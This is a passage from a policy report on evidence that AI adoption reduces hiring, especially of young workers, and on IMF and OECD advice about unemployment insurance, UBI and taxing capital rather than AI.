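In all of these surveys, managers judge how AI changed their staff numbers, which requires them to know how many people they would otherwise have employed. Suppose a firm with 100 employees has been adding ten a year, then adopts AI and adds only four. It appears in a survey as a firm that grew, although it employs six fewer people than it was on course to. Comparing the 11 per cent of AI users that shrank with the 12 per cent of other firms that did so does not help much either, because firms that adopt AI tend to differ from the others to begin with and might have been growing faster anyway.

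### Jobs that firms never created

Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) address this problem directly in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, a study for Denmark's central bank. They linked an official survey of firms' technology to a register of every wage payment in the country. They took firms that first used AI in 2023 and firms in the same industries that reported no AI use, and projected each firm's employment from its path in 2021 and 2022. They then compared how far employment in the two groups departed from their projections.

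Before 2023, employment in both groups stayed close to its path. Two years after adoption, employment at adopters had fallen about 6 per cent below its path relative to the other firms, and by late 2025 about 11 per cent. The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, where employment was about 15 per cent below its path. Total employment at large adopters stayed on its path, though they too shifted employment away from the occupations most exposed to AI. Across all adopters, employment in those occupations was 25 per cent below its path, compared with 7 per cent in other occupations.

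The shortfall in Danish employment came from reduced hiring rather than dismissals, and wages did not change. The number of employees with less than two years at the firm fell about a quarter below its expected path, and employment fell more sharply among young university graduates. The OECD's 2023 ranking would have been a poor guide to this shortfall, because it placed countries with much manufacturing and routine work most at risk and treated high-skilled occupations as safer.

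Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the shortfall. A firm's managers may adopt AI and decide to stay small as parts of one strategy. The projection is also based on 2021 and 2022, a short and unusual period just after the pandemic. If the small adopters were growing at a pace they could not sustain, a steadily widening gap would have appeared even without AI. The shortfall's concentration in exposed occupations makes this less likely to be the full explanation but does not rule it out.

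The effect on total employment in Denmark is also too small to see, because the shrinking adopters employ too few people. Industries more exposed to AI did lose jobs, but adoption accounts for only about a quarter of that pattern. By contrast, SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, cites a finding that, among other firms, those adopting business versions of AI increased employment by 10 per cent in two years. Both results can be true, since a firm can grow and still employ fewer people than its earlier trend implied, and firms that buy expensive AI systems may be expanding for other reasons.

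Payroll records from the United States show a similar pattern by age. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used data from ADP, the country's largest payroll software provider. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations had fallen 16 per cent in relative terms by September 2025, after allowing for shocks that hit whole firms, while employment of experienced workers held steady. Their update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, put the gap at 19 per cent by mid-2026. An Irish government report, covered in Gizmodo's *AI Is Starting to Show an Impact in Early Career Jobs*, likewise found that firms had adjusted mainly through hiring. The report's explanation is that leaving a post unfilled is cheaper than making someone redundant.

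The OECD is more doubtful that AI explains young people's difficulties. *Employment Outlook 2026* (OECD, 2026) reports that the unemployment gap between young graduates and the working-age population has been widening since before the pandemic in every country analysed. Large language models cannot have started that trend, and the OECD considers their role so far "limited". It blames a weaker labour market, which hits new entrants first, and longer-term changes in technology and skills. In June 2026, it had also found that in most economies, vacancies were rising faster in the industries most exposed to AI than in other industries (Lichtenberg, 2026, *OECD warns of 'scarring effects,' recession scenarios*).

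AI could still be adding to an older trend, and industry totals can hide a fall in junior jobs. There is strong evidence, up to late 2026, that AI had not yet noticeably reduced total employment. The evidence that some firms using AI were hiring fewer beginners is weaker but consistent across several countries. Most of the evidence describes the AI that firms had in 2025 or early 2026, so it is a poor basis for predicting the effects of more capable systems.

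### People whom unemployment insurance cannot reach

When the firm in the example hires four people instead of ten, nobody loses a job, so its decision creates no new unemployment insurance claims. An experienced applicant it turns away may still be drawing benefits from earlier work, but with fewer vacancies, those benefits are more likely to run out before the applicant finds a job. A graduate looking for a first job is usually not entitled to benefits.

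A government that watches insurance claims for signs of displacement could therefore miss it, though it would notice the lost revenue sooner. If the six people the firm did not hire would each have earned 2,000 euros a month and find no other work, social insurance loses 2,520 euros a month at the average contribution rates in the ILO staff paper, which total 21 per cent of earnings.

The OECD's 2019 advice to cover non-standard workers would help people with short or interrupted work records, but not people with none. Social assistance would miss graduates who live with working parents if it counted the parents' income. A UBI would reach them, as would a non-means-tested allowance for first-time jobseekers. Training might make them easier to hire, but it would give them an income only if it came with an allowance.

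In the *Employment Outlook 2026*, the OECD names unemployment insurance, active labour market policies (such as training and job-search help) and collective bargaining as the main tools for dealing with economic uncertainty and high energy costs. In the December brief on AI, it says it hopes its findings will inform workforce development and "support for displaced workers". Graduates whom no firm has hired would qualify for such support only if governments extended it beyond people who have lost a job.

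## The IMF staff note of 2024: unemployment insurance now, unconditional transfers perhaps later

The OECD gave governments little advice in 2023 on benefits for people who lose their work to AI. A year later, seven IMF economists addressed that question in *Broadening the Gains from Generative AI* (Brollo, Dabla-Norris et al., 2024), a staff note rather than a statement of IMF policy. They advised governments to make unemployment insurance more generous, combine it with retraining, and tax capital income more heavily. They advised against a UBI for now but did not rule one out for the future.

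### Robots and wages in the United States, 2000–07

The note's evidence is about industrial robots. Brollo and colleagues compared US commuting zones, groups of counties where people both live and work. They estimated each zone's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and how quickly those industries had adopted robots. They related exposure to changes in employment and average hourly wages between 2000 and 2007, allowing for differences in population, manufacturing, routine work and competition from Chinese imports. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo had already used this method to show that robots reduced employment and wages. The IMF economists also separated states with more generous unemployment insurance than the median from those with less, measuring generosity as the maximum benefit multiplied by how long it lasts.

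Wages fell about two-thirds less in the states with generous unemployment benefits. If robots cut the average wage by 3 per cent in a state with low benefits, for example, they would cut it by about 1 per cent in a similar state with high benefits. Employment fell by about the same amount in both groups of states. The note's explanation for the smaller fall in wages is that people with better benefits can wait for a job that suits their skills, or learn new skills, instead of taking the first badly paid job on offer.

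One more robot per thousand workers also raised the poverty rate by 0.3 percentage points, but the increase was mostly absent in places with more generous social assistance, measured by the cash benefit for a family of three with no income.

However, states with generous unemployment insurance may also have stronger unions or higher minimum wages, either of which could have held wages up. The effect on wages was also largest among workers without a college degree, whereas in the research that Brollo and colleagues cite, white-collar workers are the most exposed to AI, so the evidence is weakest for the workers who may soon most need unemployment insurance.

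### A model in which displaced workers find new jobs

Brollo and colleagues built a model of an advanced economy with two sectors that start out identical. Firms in both use workers, traditional capital, and automated capital that can replace workers. By 2030, automated capital becomes four times as productive in one sector, while nothing changes in the other. Firms in the automated sector need fewer workers, and those who lose their jobs can look for work in either sector. But hiring them is costly, for instance because they need retraining, so firms advertise fewer jobs and unemployment rises for a time.

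If governments change nothing, employment in the automated sector falls by 20 per cent over about 15 years, while wages rise by about 15 per cent. Unemployment ends up lower than at the start, because the other sector takes on more people than the automated one sheds. This follows from the way the model combines the output of the two sectors, *y*₁ and *y*₂, into total output:

*y* = *A*√(*y*₁*y*₂)

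Here *A* stands for general productivity. With this formula, each sector always receives half of all spending. If automation doubles *y*₁ while *y*₂ stays the same, total output rises by 41 per cent. Spending on the sector that was not automated rises by the same percentage, so its firms want more workers.

Brollo and colleagues chose the 20 per cent fall in employment as a target in advance, based on a projection by the consultancy McKinsey that automation could replace 20 to 30 per cent of working time by 2030. McKinsey's figure includes jobs that lose only some of their tasks, but in the model all the lost time becomes lost jobs. With a shock half as large, output rises by about 17 per cent and the transition is milder, though still costly.

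The note compares two ways of raising the replacement rate, which starts at 50 per cent. One is a permanent increase of 1 percentage point. The other is a temporary increase that begins once unemployment is more than 1 point above its normal level, and equals 0.6 times the previous quarter's gap between unemployment and that level. If the gap was 3 points, the replacement rate rises by 1.8 points. The note's annex gives the factor as 0.4, which would make the rise 1.2 points. For the clerk who earned 2,000 euros and gets 60 per cent of it, the temporary rule, with the factor of 0.6, would add 36 euros a month, and the permanent increase would add 20 euros.

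Temporary and permanent increases in unemployment insurance both soften the fall in what unemployed people can spend, but a temporary increase does more for overall welfare because it pays most when jobs are scarce and then ends. A permanent increase continues after the labour market has recovered, when it mainly discourages people from looking for work and keeps taxes on wages higher. Adding active labour market policies, represented in the model as a cut in the cost of hiring and retraining people, improves the result further, as unemployment rises less, wages fall less during the transition, and workers move to the other sector sooner.

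The ranking of the two increases depends on the recovery. If unemployment stayed high, the "temporary" increase would continue, and taxes on a shrinking wage bill would have to fund it. The model excludes that outcome because one of its two sectors is safe from automation and has jobs to fill. If AI automated both sectors, new jobs would have to come from elsewhere. Research cited in the note also casts doubt on how readily workers change fields. When skills are highly specific, as in information technology, labour markets have adjusted more through young people entering new fields than through older workers switching.

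Brollo and colleagues expected the worst disruption if machines became able to do all cognitive work within a relatively short period, and thought preparing for this would mean redesigning unemployment insurance. Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026) report in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that by December 2025, when the IMF held a workshop on AI, some in the technology industry already considered 8 to 10 years a conservative estimate for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can work on its own in a wide range of jobs.

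### Longer benefits and wage insurance

Real unemployment insurance is much more limited than the model's, which pays everyone who is out of work. In advanced economies the maximum duration is usually less than 12 months, and in most US states it is 26 weeks. Payments often shrink over time. Minimum contribution periods typically exclude temporary workers and people entering or re-entering the labour market.

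Brollo and colleagues therefore wanted governments to cover the self-employed and people with atypical contracts, let workers keep their entitlements when they change jobs, and pay benefits for long enough to allow retraining. There is some evidence that training works. US programmes that prepared people for jobs in particular industries raised their earnings by 14 to 38 per cent in the year after the training. For older workers, Brollo and colleagues suggested that governments compare retraining with alternatives such as early retirement.

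The note also discusses wage insurance, a temporary subsidy for displaced workers who take a new job at lower pay. If the clerk found work at 1,500 euros and the scheme covered half of her loss, she would get another 250 euros a month. She would have a reason to accept the job sooner, and she would benefit even if training did little for her. The United States has run such a scheme for workers aged 50 and over in industries hit hard by imports. But wage insurance pays nothing to people who cannot find a job.

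Social assistance would support people who are still unemployed when their insurance runs out. According to the note, it is likely to provide most of the income support in developing countries, where many people work informally. The note recommends using digital technology to reach more of these workers.

### The judgement on UBI

Brollo and colleagues describe a range of designs for social assistance, from a guaranteed minimum income, combined with training and help in finding work, to unconditional benefits for everyone, in effect a UBI. They observe that a UBI would cover the higher-income groups that AI is likely to hurt, and that this could make it very expensive.

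The 2024 note cites the IMF's *Fiscal Monitor* of October 2017 on the cost of unconditional transfers. IMF staff estimated there that paying everyone a quarter of median income would cost 6 to 7 per cent of GDP in advanced economies and 3 to 4 per cent in emerging and developing ones. ILO staff estimated 30 per cent for high-income countries, but for a benefit that reached the poverty line.

The staff note concludes that a UBI "may not be desirable at this point" because job losses are not widespread and because existing safety nets in most advanced economies give more protection at lower cost. The World Bank's comparison of UBI with targeting supports the second reason for places where existing benefits reach most of the poor. Both reasons could cease to hold, and neither is an objection of principle like Guy Ryder's at the ILO. The second also has little bearing on developing countries,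 where safety nets are thin.

In the note's conclusion, Brollo and colleagues consider a future in which the nature of work changes dramatically, for example because human labour becomes increasingly unnecessary. They write that governments would then also have to share the gains more widely through unconditional transfers, and they see a need to consider the design and infrastructure of such transfers. They don't specify whether the transfers should go to everyone or only to those in need, or what level of unemployment or fall in wages should lead a government to change course.

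That omission matters because payment systems take years to build. In the note's simulation for developing economies, countries that responded strongly within two and a half years of the shock did better than countries that responded weakly and introduced training only after five years. The simulation varied the size and speed of the response together, so it cannot show how much of the difference came from delay.

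### Capital taxes rather than an AI tax

More generous benefits need funding, but Brollo and colleagues expect AI to shift income from wages to capital, which many countries tax less. Advanced economies taxed labour and capital income at similar average rates in the early 1980s, but by 2018 the average rate on capital was almost 10 percentage points lower. Capital income is also far more concentrated. In the European countries they examined, the top tenth of wage earners receive 20 to 30 per cent of labour income, while the top tenth of recipients of capital income receive 60 to 95 per cent of it.

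The note recommends stronger corporate income taxes, a supplementary tax on excess profits in any industry, higher taxes on capital gains, and better enforcement. The IMF's *Fiscal Policy Can Help Broaden the Gains of AI to Humanity* (2024), a blog post on the note, describes the agreed global minimum tax of 15 per cent on multinational companies as a step in this direction.

Brollo and colleagues advise against a special tax on AI. Tax authorities would have to decide which software replaces workers and which helps them, and firms could relabel their assets or easily move their AI to another country. A tax could also slow the productivity growth that makes higher wages possible.

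Yet their own model gives some support to a temporary automation tax. They tested using one, instead of a wage tax, to fund unemployment benefits during the transition. It made automated capital more expensive, so firms replaced fewer workers and unemployment rose less, but it also lowered productivity and therefore wages. The tax reduced welfare when the costs of moving between sectors were modest, but increased it when those costs were high, even if the government placed no value on redistribution. They accept that the case for taxing AI is stronger if AI proves more disruptive than earlier automation.

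The advice against an AI tax therefore depends largely on practical obstacles, which would remain in a severe disruption. But the model compares the automation tax only with a tax on wages, not with the general capital taxes that the note prefers. Brollo and colleagues also cite research suggesting that taxing capital more heavily than labour can curb excessive automation without a special tax, if governments are free to change their general taxes on capital and labour.

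### The simulation of late 2025

The IMF and the Economics of Transformative AI Initiative at the University of Virginia held a workshop on 10 and 11 December 2025. On the second day, IMF staff and outside experts worked through two scenarios in a closed session. In both, AI could do a wide range of cognitive and manual tasks by the early 2030s. In one, regulation, public resistance and shortages of skills and infrastructure slowed its spread. In the other, it spread quickly through the whole economy.

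On income support, the published account by Barhoumi and colleagues goes further than the 2024 note. The participants expected taxes on wages to bring in less just as more people needed help. They thought social insurance tied to employment would work less well if AI spread rapidly, and that governments would need transfers that they could expand quickly and that had "weaker ties to formal employment". In extreme cases, they expected growing pressure to consider UBI-type programmes. Some also doubted that retraining would help, since the occupations people retrain for may also be shrinking.

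Barhoumi and colleagues warn that higher corporate taxes might replace only part of the lost revenue, because capital can move abroad. The problem would be worst for countries that use AI services but don't produce them. They favour taxing capital income at the individual level and, like the 2024 note, oppose "robot taxes".

Bloomberg reported on the exercise in the summer of 2026. According to the Ukrainian news site Internetua, which relayed the report, the participants saw the loss of white-collar jobs as the main danger, because those workers pay much of the income tax in many countries. The possible remedies it lists include taxes on wealth, luxury goods, consumption, and the use of AI or computing power.

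The exercise is weak evidence about what will happen, because it assumed rapid technical progress and recorded what small groups thought would follow. The views expressed in it are not IMF policy. But it shows that IMF staff had begun to plan for a case that the 2024 model left out, in which too few new jobs appear.

### The IMF's advice in October 2026

Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, kept closer to the 2024 advice. Her blog post of 15 October, *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* (Georgieva, 2026), recommends retraining workers, preserving flexible labour markets, and keeping traditional safety nets such as unemployment insurance. It does not propose separating income support from employment.

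Georgieva repeated the IMF's estimate that AI affects roughly 40 per cent of jobs worldwide and about 60 per cent in advanced economies. These figures measure exposure, so they include jobs that AI may improve as well as jobs it may eliminate. She saw "no apparent impact on the job market" so far, though IMF research on Asia and the Pacific had found a fall of about 10 per cent in employers' demand in the most exposed occupations.

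She sounded more worried at the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank in Bangkok that week, where she called AI's effect on jobs a "slow-moving tsunami". Fore (2026), in *IMF chief warns AI’s ‘slow-moving tsunami’ is coming*, reports that she was most concerned about young people, who would normally start in the routine jobs that AI is taking over. She said that AI was shifting the demand for people, not reducing it, but that this might change. Tharman Shanmugaratnam, Singapore's president, argued on the same stage that governments should treat the loss of first jobs as a long-term structural problem and not wait for a crisis.

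Georgieva expected the net effect on jobs to be positive, partly because people who gain from the AI boom would spend more on services. But she conceded that "services don't pay a lot" and that graduates might end up serving coffee (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI*). Unemployment insurance would not help these graduates, because they have jobs. Wage insurance would not help either, because it covers part of a drop from an earlier wage, and they had no earlier wage. A top-up for low earners or a UBI would help.

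An October 2026 article in the Thai newspaper bangkokbiznews describes a debate in Bangkok over taxing chips, computing power or AI services. Such taxes might reduce AI's effect on employment but would delay gains in productivity and wages, the same trade-off as in the 2024 model. *IMF Wants Tax Systems Ready for AI Age* (Mann, 2026) reports that in November the IMF still proposed no AI tax but wanted tax systems to adapt because AI may shrink taxable income.

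Governments have little spare money to act on this advice. In a speech in Singapore a week before the meetings, Georgieva urged them to cut debt and restrain public spending while protecting the most vulnerable (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF chief urges countries to do more to curb debt*). A government that did as she urged would have to raise taxes or cut other spending to pay for longer and more generous unemployment benefits.
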